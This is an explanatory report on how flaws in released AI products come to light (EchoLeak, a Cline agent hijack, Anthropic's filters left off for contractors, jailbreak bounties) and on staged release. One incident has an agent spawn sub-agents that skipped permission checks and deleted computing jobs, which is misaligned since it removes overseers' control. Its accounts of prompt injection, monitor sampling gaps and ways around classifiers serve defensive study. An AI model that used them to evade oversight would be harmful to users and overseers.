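In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and named it EchoLeak. It let a stranger steal a user's confidential information by sending a single email. The victim did not have to click on anything, and the theft happened when they later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the product had been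 in wide use for months before the flaw was found.

The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft privately the same month. Microsoft made partial repairs in the spring and completed the fix in May on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything. Aim Security published the details on June 11, at least 131 days after the report and well beyond the usual 90. Because of the delay, criminals could not learn the method from the publication while it still worked.

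Microsoft had given Copilot a filter for planted instructions and further safeguards on what its answers could contain, and the researchers had to get past all of them. The flaw depended partly on how Copilot worked with other Microsoft software, so testing the model alone could not have revealed it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete theft of data from an AI product in real use. However, there were no known victims, and Microsoft reported no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly Microsoft searched its records. A victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that no one was attacked.

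Outsiders also find many of the jailbreaks in released models. Anthropic aims to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined, which suggests that it isn't there yet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's risk report, Mowshowitz concludes that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods are. The institute is an invited tester with unusual access, though, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary customer would do as well.

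### Flaws that users notice

On January 21, 2026, customers began reporting that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, even though their organisations had set a rule to prevent this. A coding error had exposed messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft issued an advisory on February 3, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft began the repair in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

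A red team that imitates criminals could easily have missed this flaw, because it occurred without anyone attacking or tricking Copilot. A routine test of the confidentiality rule in every mail folder would have found it.

Microsoft emphasised that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, since people's sent messages and drafts are mostly their own writing. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this overlooks why organisations label emails. The objection is fair, because customers had set Copilot not to process those emails and it did so anyway. A law firm that had promised its clients to keep their letters away from AI tools would have broken that promise without knowing it.

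The flaw may also have existed before January 21, the date of the first known complaint. Intelligibberish treats that date as the day the flaw appeared. But before anyone could complain, someone had to receive a summary, recognise that it came from a protected email and realise that this shouldn't have happened.

Anthropic's staff have also run into flaws through their heavy use of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

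Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered none of these agents, and people found out only because of the deletions. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

Users are good at noticing damage that interrupts their work. If the agent had copied the jobs' data to the wrong place and left the jobs running, the employee might never have noticed.

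### Flaws that attackers use

Cline is an AI coding assistant that programmers download about 418,000 times a month. Its developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, where anyone could file one. On January 1, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately warned them that an outsider could hijack this agent, according to Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news. An outsider who did so could ultimately publish updates to Cline itself.

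According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an attacker was already at work on January 28. Khan sent a last email on February 7, which the developers ignored, and published his findings two days later. The developers had taken no visible action during 39 days of private warnings, but they fixed the flaw about 30 minutes after he published.

According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. Cline's developers published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as obsolete seven minutes later.

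Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites figures from the security company StepSecurity showing roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. Cline's usual rate would give about 4,700. Programmers seem to have kept installing the product much as usual, with no sign that anything was wrong. Some downloads come from automated systems, so the number of people affected was probably lower than the number of downloads.

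The attacker used the update to install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. Cline emphasises in its *Postmortem* (2026) that the update delivered no malicious code, and OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But the attacker could have used the same credential to install one that stole users' passwords.

Khan may have unintentionally helped the attacker. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* reports his statement that he tested the flaw on his own copy of Cline's project, and that someone else found the test there and used it against the real project. If he is right, the flaw was effectively public before he announced it, and the developers' silence did even more harm than it seemed. A developer can also fix a flaw and still leave users in danger. The credential the attacker had stolen still worked eight days after the repair, because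 fixing the flaw did not revoke it.

Attackers can also be people to whom the developer has given some access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an access key, a code that lets a program use a model. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic learned of the problem. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes and found no theft of customers' data or of the models themselves, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

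### Flaws in the developer's own records

A developer's logs can reveal a flaw that neither the victim nor any outsider noticed, but only if somebody searches them. Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, and found incidents going back to April. Mowshowitz points out that events at OpenAI prompted the review. The first search missed one incident, which dated from January, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months.

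Searching everything is expensive, so developers take samples. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors check a quarter of certain important actions by its internal coding agents but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic, where a single bad exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. A second program then removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

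The monitors also have flaws. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic left certain weaknesses out of the public version of its report to keep people and future models from learning about them. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious those weaknesses are.

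Anthropic has agreed to keep no data from some customers, so it has nothing to search later. It now wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because attacks spread over many requests are hard to detect without it. Those customers have good reasons to object. A hospital that sends patients' records to a model may accept a somewhat greater risk of an undetected attack rather than let another company store the records for a month.

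### The filters that were off for eleven months

The most serious failure in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was a gap in classifier coverage, not a clever attack. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude to help train it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

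The cause was a setting intended only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the recording of dangerous requests. The staff who review flagged requests therefore never received any from these platforms. The conversations themselves still existed, but someone would have had to go back and read them.

Outside companies had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic admits that many of these companies had no screening that could stop the people the filters were meant to stop, and that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the companies, for example as a red-teamer.

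Testing the filters could not have revealed this, because a red team that attacks the public product learns only how well the filters work when they are running. Suppose the filters stop 99% of dangerous requests in testing, but 1% of such requests arrive by a route where the filters are off. About 2% of all dangerous requests will then get through, twice as many as the test implies. Even perfect filters would not stop the 1% that arrive by that route.

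To find such a gap, a developer has to list every route to the model and test each one with a request that the filters should block. The test takes no skill at jailbreaking, but knowing all the routes is difficult, particularly in a company where different teams have built them for different purposes.

Checking the totals might also have revealed the problem. Some of these contractors were paid to write dangerous requests, so zero flags in 133 million exchanges should have looked strange. A safeguard that flags nothing may be working perfectly or may be disconnected, and the developer needs a way to tell which.

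Mowshowitz concludes from the episode that if someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route without classifiers and had not needed a jailbreak.

#### Did anyone misuse the gap?

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written during the eleven months. According to Constantin, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the other 62.

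This is fairly good evidence that no contractor openly spent weeks planning a weapon. Anthropic argues that a person would need sustained help to get much closer to building one, and that such help would leave many transcripts, any of which the review might catch. Mowshowitz is less sure that the help would have to be sustained, because somebody might be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

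The 378 red-teaming transcripts are also harder to dismiss than the others, because a malicious red-teamer's questions would look much like an honest one's. Anthropic names red-teaming as a job through which an attacker could have got access, so we can't assume that every participant was honest just because the exercise was meant to find flaws.

Anthropic's main concern is that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right worry. When the company published an assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons in February 2026, the filters had been off on these platforms for about nine months. It has since revised that assessment for the worse. Its staff had assessed the filters without knowing where they were running, but they had not lied about them.

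### What the public records leave out

Nobody keeps a complete list of flaws in released AI products. The available records depend heavily on who found a flaw and whether that person had a reason to talk about it.

Public records probably exaggerate the share of flaws that researchers find first. Researchers usually want credit, so they publish unless a confidentiality agreement stops them, and customers complain when something visibly goes wrong. A criminal with a working attack has a strong reason to keep quiet and may keep using it until someone notices. EchoLeak is well documented because its finders wrote about it, while the attack on Cline came to light only because the attacker published an update to thousands of people.

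Developers' reports on misuse are even less suitable for counting flaws. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people had abused its models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company described these as the most notable and novel cases it had identified, not as typical misuse. Anthropic's report can't include abuse that the company failed to detect. It also includes attempts that the company's systems blocked, such as a request for help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily. Blocked requests shouldn't be counted as flaws, because they are a sign that a safeguard worked.

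Much of the public information about these incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI investigated and published its findings, but Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that it was not obliged to reveal so much. After Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents from its own tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to ask which of them the company had reported to any government body, affected party or the public. The letter also asked what period the company's review had covered and whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents, though there was a fourth.

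This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Anthropic looks bad in this section largely because it published a 186-page report on its own failures. A company that publishes nothing may have had fewer failures or more.

Public incident databases have a different weakness, as they often depend on someone else noticing a problem first. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) is dated February 18, four weeks after customers first complained to Microsoft. Its AI-generated summary attributes "privacy breaches" to the flaw, but Microsoft maintained that nobody had gained access to anything new, so a researcher counting privacy breaches would have to decide which account to accept.

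Of the two Copilot flaws, EchoLeak has an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, while Microsoft tracked the problem with confidential emails as a fault in its service. Anyone who counted only catalogue entries would probably miss the second flaw, even though it is the one known to have affected customers' emails.

Even so, an absence of reports is occasionally informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that if criminals could reliably hijack other people's agents, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free computing. Nobody appears to have built a significant operation of this kind. The argument has some force, because many victims would notice the stolen work on their bills. It is much weaker for a criminal who wants one confidential file, since copying it adds almost nothing to the bill.

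## How does staged release limit harm while flaws are being found?

Customers will always run into some flaws that testers missed, but a staged release lets the developer choose how many customers face them at first and how much those customers could lose.

### What a developer can widen

A developer can control who has access, what the system may do, how much people may use it, and which safeguards apply. It can relax each restriction separately.

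Limiting what an agent can do reduces how much each user can lose. An agent that needs its user's approval before buying anything may still follow a planted instruction, but the user has a chance to stop the payment.

Usage limits slow attackers who need many attempts. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker allowed 100 tries a day will need ten days on average, which gives the developer time to notice them.

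A developer can also vary the safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The public gets Fable, which doesn't necessarily perform much worse. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

### GPT-2 and the scale of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale, so it initially held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November.

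OpenAI and its outside partners used the time between stages for research. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It also reported that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, that its detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

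The survey is a good example of how evidence from one stage can inform the next. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't see what they did with it. The delay also achieved less than OpenAI had planned, because two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

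Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). From most closed to most open, the levels are a system that only the developer can use, gradual release, use through a website, use through a programming interface, a downloadable model, and a fully open system. Outsiders can study a more open system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over it.

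The stages of OpenAI's GPT-2 release differed only in the size of the model. People could download the model at every stage, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was out. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their main models on their own servers, so they can restrict or withdraw them.

### One full cycle: Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms on websites where the user is already logged in. Anthropic began piloting it on August 26, 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

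Anthropic first limited what Claude could do. Users chose which websites Claude could visit, and Claude had to ask before publishing something, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some kinds of sites altogether, including financial services.

Before the pilot, testers attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email got Claude to delete the user's messages. These tests used an experimental mode in which Claude acted mostly without asking for confirmation, so attacks would probably succeed less than 11.2% of the time against users who kept confirmations on.

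On another set of four browser-specific attack types, the new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts. The smallest test that could produce a rate of 35.7% is 14 attempts with five successes. If the test was that small, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

Anthropic then gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers access. It asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It planned to watch for attacks and unsafe behaviour that its own tests had not produced, and use them to retrain the model and its classifiers.

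Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers on November 24 and to its other paid plans on December 18. It had said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before widening access, but it had not named a figure, so outsiders could not check whether it had met that condition.

In 2026, Anthropic moved the extension from a test version to general release and began letting Claude act without approval for each step, while a classifier checks whether each action matches the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that none of the attacks in the original test still worked against its newer models, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced that test with a harder one that uses attacks from professional red-teamers.

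The harder test makes Anthropic's decision to open the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 look riskier. When Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards available that month, 16.7% of the attacks that reached the model succeeded. Criminals may not have had attacks that good at the time, but customers' safety depended on their not having them. With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

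Cutting the attack success rate from 11.2% to 0.3% makes each user much safer, but it doesn't guarantee fewer victims. Suppose every user meets one planted attack a year. At 11.2%, 1,000 users would suffer about 112 successful attacks. At 0.3%, a million users would suffer about 3,000. The total is about 27 times higher because the number of users grew 1,000-fold while the risk to each fell about 37-fold. Widening access may still be worthwhile, since the product's benefits also grow with the number of users, but the decision should take into account the expected number of victims as well as the success rate.

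### Mythos, and flaws in other people's software

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos mainly to protect other people from the model's users, unlike the Claude in Chrome pilot, which protected users from attackers.

Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding flaws in ordinary software that criminals could have used it to break into computers around the world. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software so they could find and fix the flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) accepts the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

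Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total as critical or high severity.

People used Mythos to find these flaws in other software, not in Mythos itself. The flaws are good evidence that a limited release can give defenders a head start, but almost no evidence of how easily someone could jailbreak Mythos or hijack an agent that runs on it. A bank's security team that has Mythos to check the bank's software has little reason to spend time attacking Mythos.

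The two purposes also call for different conditions for widening access. A developer can release a browser agent more widely once attacks on it rarely succeed. That condition isn't enough for Mythos, because criminals could still misuse it even if it were harder to hijack. Anthropic could have waited until other companies had repaired the flaws in their software, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, disclosing and patching those flaws as the bottleneck. Anthropic instead released the Fable models, which have stronger safeguards.

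### Three tiers of verified access

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic combined Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals. The resulting *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and applicants who pass stricter checks face fewer safeguards.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
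| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and describe their security work. A company that wants Red Team Access also has to provide evidence of its testing work, check its staff's backgrounds and control their devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access. No tier allows extortion, election interference or the mass destruction of data.

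Vetting people is not enough if somebody else can use their account. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview used an access key for about two weeks. Members of the programme who still use such keys must replace them at least every seven days. That rule would have cut off the contractors sooner, unless they could have obtained the new key in the same way.

Anthropic also generally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations that already have an agreement to store nothing. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The tiers are therefore a form of staged release in which each customer can move up or down separately.

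### GPT-5.6 and the government's first look

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch. In June 2026, two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, although OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that OpenAI had shared their names with the government. The public release followed 13 days later, on July 9.

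OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Classifiers check GPT-5.6's answers as the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. A company repairing its own software may ask some of the same questions as a criminal, so these checks will sometimes block legitimate requests, which twenty companies doing their normal work are well placed to notice.

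They are much less likely to discover a jailbreak. OpenAI looked for jailbreaks through automated red-teaming and through hired experts, who continued their attacks during the preview. The automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips, which is about 80 years of work for a single chip.

The government made its request while it was still working out a general procedure. In his June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. The order expressly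 rules out a compulsory licence.

People disagree about how voluntary this is. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had already been released. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI can hardly have ignored this when the government made its request two weeks later. The paper accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but argues that Congress should set the rules and courts should be able to review each decision.

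The withdrawal lasted 19 days. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted it, and the government had no agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous. Businesses that depended on the models lost them without warning. If the report had arrived during a small pilot, a pause would have disrupted far fewer customers. It would be a pity if developers discouraged such reports, though the sudden loss of a product gives them an obvious reason to.

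The government finished the framework in early August but has not published it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable and that some tests should stay secret. But she wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long the review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal and what the public will learn. She argues that if the review isn't finished by its deadline, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

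She is right that the secrecy has a drawback. Customers know that the government cleared GPT-5.6 for release, but they can't tell how much safer that makes them without knowing what the government tested or what would have counted as failure. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. The government later refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

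### Will anyone attack a pilot?

A criminal who plants instructions on a web page wants a lot of victims. If a billion people use web browsers and a pilot gives 1,000 of them an agent, about one visitor in a million is vulnerable. The pilot could run for months without a real attack, however easy the agent is to exploit. Small pilots are also unlikely to reveal rare flaws of any kind.

The choice of participants makes this worse. Anthropic asked for people without sensitive setups and told them to avoid using Claude on financial, legal and medical sites. That was responsible, but it meant the pilot could reveal little about the places where a hijacked agent would do the most damage.

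Anthropic's answer is that it collects attacks from its own attack programs, outside red-teamers and real use, and trains Claude against all of them, so it doesn't have to wait for criminals. It uses the pilot to learn what people ask for and which sites they visit, which its staff couldn't fully reproduce in a test. This is a good answer, but neither of Anthropic's announcements gives the number of real attacks on pilot users, so it is hard to tell how much the pilot added.

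The first serious attacks may come late, once a product has enough users to be worth attacking. A developer therefore needs to be able to narrow access again even at the last stage, when doing so will inconvenience the most customers.

### Who is left outside

Restricted access keeps out some of the people who are best at finding flaws. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access under the government's process by August, with no published criteria for who got it. De Mooy also worries that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for early access.

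Anthropic has answered part of this complaint. An independent researcher or bug bounty hunter can apply for Defense Access and, if approved, use Mythos 5.2. In April, only selected organisations could use any Mythos model. But individuals can't apply for the two higher tiers, however skilled they are. The programme is meant for testing other software with Claude, so a person who tries to break Claude's own safeguards may look like someone whose access Anthropic would withdraw, unless they have also joined its bounty for jailbreaks.

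OpenAI complains more broadly that the government's process keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the GPT-5.6 preview as the quickest way to a wide release, but doesn't want such previews to become the long-term default. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but a hospital that can't get the new model is no better protected if criminals find another way to get one.

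### The pressure to widen early

A developer that spends longer on a pilot may lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition can lead developers to finish testing too soon. It can also lead them to start sooner. When Anthropic announced its browser pilot, it said the work was "especially urgent" partly because rival browser agents were appearing.

Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that the public release would intensify competition, days after Anthropic had brought back Fable 5. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI had said that it expected to admit more companies the following week and to release the model widely within weeks. It could still have changed its plans if the preview had gone badly, but a company that has announced a timetable will find it harder to stop than one that has announced a test the product must pass.

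OpenAI would reply that it had already spent weeks attacking and strengthening the safeguards, and that the government had wanted the extra stage. That is fair, so the 13 days are poor evidence of how long OpenAI would choose to run its own pilot. Developers would guard against haste better by publishing their conditions for widening access before they admit the first customer. Anthropic did not publish measurable conditions in advance for its browser agent.

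### Weights that nobody can recall

Staged release depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). People can then copy the files, remove the safeguards and keep using the old version after the developer releases a better one.

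Developers cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it, so the last chance to catch a serious flaw comes before release, and an early check seems especially valuable. The White House has nevertheless left open models out of its review framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so its reviewers will examine only models that a developer could still withdraw. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework to companies.

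Developers of open models can still release them in stages. They can run a model on their own servers for a few months and publish the weights only after fixing the flaws that customers and testers find, or they can start with a smaller version, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Once the weights are public, independent researchers can attack the model on their own computers without asking permission or risking their accounts, which removes one drawback of restricted access. If they find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but has to persuade people to switch.

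## Which methods find flaws soonest?

Finding flaws early matters most when a developer can't withdraw the model after release. Published figures on which method is quickest are less helpful than they look, because people measure the time to discovery in three different ways and often don't make clear which one they used.

### Three clocks

Suppose a company releases an email assistant on March 1. A researcher starts testing it on June 1 and finds a serious flaw on June 3, after ten hours of work. The company fixes it on June 30. The search clock, which starts when somebody begins looking, shows ten hours of work, or two calendar days. The release clock shows 94 days from launch to discovery. The repair clock shows 27 days from discovery to fix.

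The search clock measures how hard the flaw is to find, so a developer can use it to decide how long to test. The release clock depends heavily on when people start looking, and in this example nobody was looking in April or May. Customers care most about the 121 days from release to fix, because a criminal could have attacked them during that time.

Businesses had been using Microsoft's Copilot for months when researchers found EchoLeak, but that delay is not evidence that the flaw was hard to find. The time from release to discovery also depends on what counts as a discovery. If Anthropic is right to dispute the Fable 5 jailbreak that SecurityWeek reported, the report did not mark a discovery, and the time to the first one was still increasing.

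Red-teaming before release always finds flaws soonest if time is counted from release, because its findings come before that date. The methods are harder to compare when time is counted from the start of each search.

### Anthropic's two tests of the same idea

Anthropic has published unusually detailed records of two searches for a universal jailbreak. Both targeted its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that a model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden content.

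The first search was a private bounty. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 of them were active. They had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the reward was up to $15,000. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that they spent over 3,000 hours trying. Nobody found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten.

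Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Invited experts and the public tested different versions of the system, which may explain why the public found in a week what the experts had not found in two months. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the research paper on the method, that the prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic from Claude's website. Refusing that much makes attacks much easier to block, but it also meant Anthropic could not have sold the prototype. By the time of the demo, Anthropic had built a practical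 version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than Claude did without filters.

The demo's participants also got faster feedback. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas people in the bounty usually got one retry after learning which of their answers had passed. Anthropic points out that a criminal would have no grader like this and would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked.

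### Luck could explain the difference

Even if the two systems had been equally hard to beat, the results could be consistent. Based on the one find in 3,700 hours, the estimated average rate is one per 3,700 hours. If finds come at random at that rate, the chance of finding nothing in *h* hours is e^(−*h*/3,700). A 3,000-hour bounty on the same system would therefore have had about a 44% chance (e^(−0.81)) of finding nothing.

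The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious, since Sharma and colleagues' average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The chance of finding nothing falls to 28% at 4,720 hours and 13% at 7,417, so finding nothing would be unremarkable in either case.

The 3,700-hour figure excludes most of the people who tried the demo. In total, 13,960 users spent over 10,000 hours on it. At an average rate of one find per 10,000 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would find nothing 62% of the time.

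All of these calculations estimate a rate from a single event, which is very unreliable. With one find in 3,700 hours, a 95% confidence interval runs from one find per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours. The two tests therefore can't show whether universal jailbreaks became easier to find.

The four people who answered every question are somewhat better evidence. Four in 3,700 hours is one per 925 hours, and at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours is only about 4%. No report in the bounty answered all ten questions, even when Anthropic accepted answers with half the detail of an unprotected model's. This suggests the demo was easier, as expected after such a large cut in refusals. The comparison is rough because the bounty asked for one method that worked on every question, while people could use several to get through the demo.

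The public demo did have a clear advantage in calendar time, because its participants put in about 530 hours a day, compared with roughly 80 in the bounty. A flaw that takes 3,700 hours of work to find would take the demo's crowd a week and the bounty's group about a month and a half. A large crowd can therefore find a flaw sooner even if its members are no more productive per hour. The demo was also cheaper, since Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for it and $95,000 for the bounty.

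The bounty did expose a mistake, though, in how engineers had connected the filter, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to this mistake. Anthropic reasonably didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers, but an attacker could still have exploited it.

### The follow-up, and the hours of people who succeed

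*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes further bounties on four versions of the filters. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found no universal jailbreak for the newest version. At the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of that length would find none 63% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of progress.

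The count of lesser flaws is more useful. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if it gets adequate answers to more than five of the eight questions. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the older filters and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The newest filters are probably better, but the difference could be due to chance.

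Participants also found four universal jailbreaks in the older filters, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. This average is far below the 3,700 hours per find because it counts only the people who succeeded. If 100 people each search for 27 hours and one succeeds, that person will report 27 hours, but the whole search took 2,700. A developer planning a bounty should plan for the total hours, while a criminal who happened to have the right idea would need closer to 27.

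The same problem affects the follow-up's claim that the newest filters had the highest minimum discovery time. That minimum of 30 hours comes from one find, and it could have been five hours if another participant had been luckier.

One of the four versions allows a more direct comparison between searchers. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it and found no universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This is good evidence that a developer can't judge a search by its length without knowing who was searching.

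### The UK institute's times

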